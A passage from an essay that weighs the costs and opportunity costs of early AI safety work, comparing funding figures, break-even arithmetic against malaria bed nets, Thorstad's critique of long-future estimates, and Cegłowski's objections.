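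How much the early safety work mattered depends on what OpenAI would have done in 2022 with a capable language model and no tested way to control its behavior. It might have released the model anyway. Or it might have limited access to programmers and spent some years developing a method, in which case the early work gained little time for safety and lost some by making an earlier release possible.

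## What early work costs and what it displaces

Starting AI safety work early, even if useful, isn't worthwhile if the same people and money could have done more good elsewhere. The resources used in the years around 2015 are easy to add up because so few people were working on AI safety.

### Thirty people and a large gift

In 2014 two institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did nearly all the AI safety work and spent $1.75 million between them. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, puts the field's spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Farquhar counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the danger from AI far above human level, and he had to guess what companies spent. Probably no more than 30 people worldwide did such research in 2015. At the end of 2016 MIRI, still the largest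 group, had seven research fellows, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

Musk's $10 million was therefore about three times what the whole field spent in the year he gave it. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, distributed the money. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers shared $6.5 million in the first round. GiveWell noted at the time that applicants had asked for nearly $100 million. Even so, in *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours thought by early 2016 that the field was shorter of people than of money.

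The field has grown a lot since then. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts about $111 million from grant-makers in 2024 and estimates, more roughly, that four AI companies spend $32 million a year on their safety teams. Both figures leave out most university research. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research, though this count relies on guesses from team pages and publications. A single grant can now exceed the whole field's early budgets. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant to the nonprofit Redwood Research.

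Spending on AI itself was already far larger than spending on AI safety in 2015. The US National Science Foundation put $195 million that year into the division that covers AI, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Investors' deals with AI start-ups came to about $5 billion in 2016, according to provisional data from AI Impacts. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will spend $1.019 trillion on data centres, chips and other equipment for AI in 2026, as reported in Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). McKinsey's narrower estimate is $769 billion, as reported in The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026).

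| | Around 2015 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI safety | $3.3 million (2015), $6.6 million (2016) | about $143 million (2024) |
| Full-time AI safety workers | about 30 (2015) | about 1,100 (2025) |
| Investment in AI | about $5 billion, start-ups only (2016) | about $1 trillion, equipment only (2026) |

In 2016, investors put about $760 into AI start-ups for every dollar spent on safety. If safety spending has quadrupled since 2024, which is a generous guess, companies are now spending about $1,800 on equipment for every dollar spent on safety. The two ratios measure different things, but neither is evidence that safety work has taken much away from AI development.

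### What $10 million has to achieve

A fairer rival for the money is a charity that reliably saves lives. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from dying of malaria. At that price, Musk's gift could have saved 2,000 people. To do as much good by preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by:

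(10,000,000 / 5,000) / 8,000,000,000 = 1 / 4,000,000

Even a reduction as small as 1 in 4 million can be hard to achieve if the danger was small to begin with, because the gift can't remove more risk than exists.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Share of it that $10 million must remove |
|---|---|
| 5%, a typical median in Grace's surveys | 1 part in 200,000 |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 | 1 part in 15,000 |
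| 1 in 10,000 | 1 part in 400 |
| 1 in a million | a quarter |

People could therefore disagree about the danger as widely as the superforecasters and the AI researchers do and still agree that the gift was worth making. Somebody who puts the danger at one in a million should have bought bed nets instead. For estimates between those, the decision depends mostly on how much early work could reduce the risk. If nobody in 2015 could do anything useful, the gift did nothing to reduce it, and 2,000 people died whom bed nets could have saved.

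The calculation counts lives saved by either route equally, though a small child saved from malaria has more years left to live than the average adult. Correcting for that might double the break-even figure, but the other uncertainties matter much more.

The same arithmetic applies to larger sums. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had spent about $336 million on AI safety by the time *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* was published. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved about 67,000 people, so the break-even reduction in risk rises to 1 in 119,000. But only about 12% of the foundation's giving went to safety work. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have given more to global health, including work against malaria, than to any other cause.

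### Can anyone know the number?

Nobody can measure a 1-in-4-million change in the chance of something that has never happened. Intuition doesn't help either, because people's answers about extinction risk vary widely with the wording of the question.

The effect of a $10 million gift can be estimated from three guesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that more research could avert, that the next billion dollars of research would remove a tenth of that risk, and that $10 million would achieve a hundredth of what the billion does. The gift then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is 40 times the break-even figure. But if each guess is ten times too high, the true effect is 1 in 100 million, and bed nets do 25 times as much good. Three errors of that size are quite possible. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model would favour the early gift more than this example does, because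 the field was so small.

Some estimates of this kind are more reliable. Thorstad cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life they could be expected to save. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters, so the probabilities rest on a record of past impacts, whereas AI researchers have no such record to work from.

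Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who writes the blog Idle Words, thinks this way of reasoning is a trick. In *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, he calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism", and he says people can use them to convince themselves that they need to do very strange things. The objection works well against someone who starts with trillions of future beings and accepts any probability above zero. It works less well against the break-even sum, which counts only people now alive. Most people who fear AI also don't think the danger is tiny. The small number in the sum is the effect of one gift, just as a single vote or vaccination has a small effect on a large outcome.

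### Help or harm

The calculation also assumes that the money makes people safer. If a gift is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is a tenth of that amount, so $10 million would have to be able to change the risk by 1 in 400,000 to match the bed nets.

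80,000 Hours saw this problem at the time. A month after Musk and others announced OpenAI as a billion-dollar project, it expected the project both to bring human-level AI sooner and to attract more money to safety, and called the balance between the two "pretty unclear". Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute and later funded OpenAI's nonprofit, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. By November 2025 that stake was worth an estimated $500 million. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to charity, but the investment had helped a leading developer grow.

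Musk's research grants seem less likely than his support for OpenAI to have brought a catastrophe closer. They paid for projects such as AI Impacts, and it is hard to see how its surveys would bring one much closer. The effect of technical work is less clear. A commenter on the funding overview suspects that interpretability and similar research may add to the danger, because companies need some ability to steer a model before they can sell it.

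Policy can also backfire. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a powerful but controllable tool, like electricity or the internet. If that is right, they argue, drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse and leave society with the familiar harms of new technology, such as inequality. In 2015 GiveWell thought it was too early to press for regulation, but guessed that careful study would make bad rules less likely.

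These doubts apply to some kinds of safety work far more than others, so a single verdict on whether the whole field does more good than harm isn't very informative. A donor can choose the projects least likely to speed up AI or to entrench a bad policy.

### How many future lives?

Some advocates would respond to the uncertainty by pointing to the number of future lives at stake. Bostrom imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion. That makes 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each, so lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. If all those lives count, spending $10 million would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 5 trillion.

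Thorstad objects that preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure the next billion years. Humanity also has to survive every later century, and the chance that it gets through N centuries, with a risk r in each, is:

chance of survival = (1 − r)^N

For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million. People who worry about these dangers often put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, which is about a hundred thousand times higher. The reduction in risk that Bostrom presents as minute would therefore have to be enormous, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

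The risk from other causes also shrinks the future that a safety project can save. If it stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete about four more centuries after this one. If it stays at 1%, the figure is 99. With 10 billion people in each century, the break-even reduction for $10 million changes as follows:

| Lives counted | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 1 in 4 million |
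| Future people too, at 20% risk per century | 1 in 24 million |
| Future people too, at 1% risk per century | 1 in 500 million |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives | 1 in 5 trillion |

People who think the world is very dangerous can therefore expect few future lives, and including those lives raises the estimated benefit only sixfold. Thorstad applied the same reasoning to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. Under the most favourable model, the programme cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $50 and $200 with a total risk of 20% per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad adds that future populations may be much smaller than these models assume.

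Thorstad's argument is sound against anyone who relies on 10^16 lives, but it barely changes the calculation for people alive today. It also assumes that the risk stays the same from century to century. Many people who fear AI expect the danger to fall to a permanently low level once humanity gets through this period, which would make the future long again. Thorstad mostly leaves that hypothesis aside in this paper, but it is a large assumption that anyone who uses Bostrom's figure has to defend.

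### Clever people and open drains

Early safety work may take more from other problems in attention than in money. In a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", Cegłowski compares AI risk to string theory because clever people enjoy both and can't test either by experiment. He argues that people who believe trillions of lives depend on AI risk can't rationally work on anything else, whether malaria, war or global warming. He also says that the technology industry was filling homes with microphones and building a system of social control while the people in charge were "distracted by a crazy idea". He wanted them to think about how people use AI to exploit one another.

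Cegłowski had a good case against some of the research, including MIRI's mathematics, then the field's largest technical programme. But thirty people are a very small part of the world's talent, and their work on AI safety can't explain why a whole industry neglected privacy. His own opening example is the physicists at Los Alamos who checked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which he calls a legitimate concern. The check occupied a few people for a short time, and it didn't prevent others from worrying about nuclear war. He argues that AI is different because physicists understood nuclear reactions, whereas our understanding of the mind resembles alchemy. This is a reason to expect less from early research, but it also makes it harder to be sure the danger is imaginary.

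AI safety now draws on more people. Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and up to 100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451*. Whether hiring them is a loss depends on what they would otherwise do. A machine learning specialist who leaves safety research is more likely to join a company that builds AI than to work on malaria.

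Money, by contrast, may soon be plentiful. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. Stan points out that this awkwardly makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices.

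Public attention is harder to count than money or staff. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that the contradictory demands of rival camps may cause lawmakers and the public to miss AI's real consequences. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this worry in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that one fear displaces the other. But legislators have limited time, and the experiments can't show how they would otherwise have used the hours they spent on extinction risk.

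### Warning too soon

Hanson and Cotton-Barratt both feared that early alarms would make the public stop listening. Cegłowski illustrates how this can happen by imagining visitors in robes who give an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. He says a sensible person should still notice the robes. To him, talk of AI risk came with too many other strange beliefs, such as immortality through nanotechnology and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. An audience that reacts this way may dismiss a sound argument because of who is making it.

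Safety organisations knew they could lose public trust. Farquhar found little work on public outreach in 2016, largely because the groups were afraid of presenting the issue badly. Their caution limited the loss of trust, and most of their work was research, which doesn't reduce public trust if nobody outside the field hears of it. A confident prediction with a date is a far greater risk to that trust.

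The early warnings don't seem to have ruined the subject's reputation. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Musk, had publicly agreed that AI development should be paced. Still, a more sober campaign might have persuaded people sooner. Waiting can also damage a technology's reputation. Tuna gives the example of nuclear power, which she says American regulators nearly abolished after early accidents that better rules might have prevented.

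### Research that serves both

Defenders of early work often reply that people don't have to choose between addressing present and future harms. GiveWell thought that much of the research might help with surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment even if it never affected advanced AI. The programme Musk funded invited proposals on all three. Its topics included labour market forecasts and ways for a society with few jobs to flourish, the subject Ng wanted people to discuss instead of evil AI. The later work on human feedback also improved products that people already used.

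The overlap is limited because research that makes a system reliable helps whoever owns it, including a government that spies on its citizens. Cegłowski was mainly concerned with power, and alignment doesn't settle who should have it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a democracy or legal system that isn't ready for it.

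Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) carry this further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they announced a new research organisation in November and set out the views behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organisations. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. Making one company's model safe, or keeping it from spreading, therefore can't be enough, because somebody else will have another. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures, for example by repairing software quickly or detecting an epidemic early.

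They give no figures for the neglect, and its extent depends on what one counts. Governments and companies already spend far more on cybersecurity and public health than anyone spends on alignment, although little of that spending is planned with advanced AI in mind. Resilience would also be a weak defence against the AI in Alexander's third step, which could overpower humanity.

Spending early money on defences such as backups of hospital records, though, avoids several of the objections to the research of 2015. A hospital can back up its records without knowing how a future machine will work, and the backup is useful even if no such machine is built. Critics who want attention on present harms would have less to object to, since criminals already attack hospitals. The work is slow because it involves thousands of organisations with old equipment and small budgets, and they could not finish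 it in the months after a warning sign.
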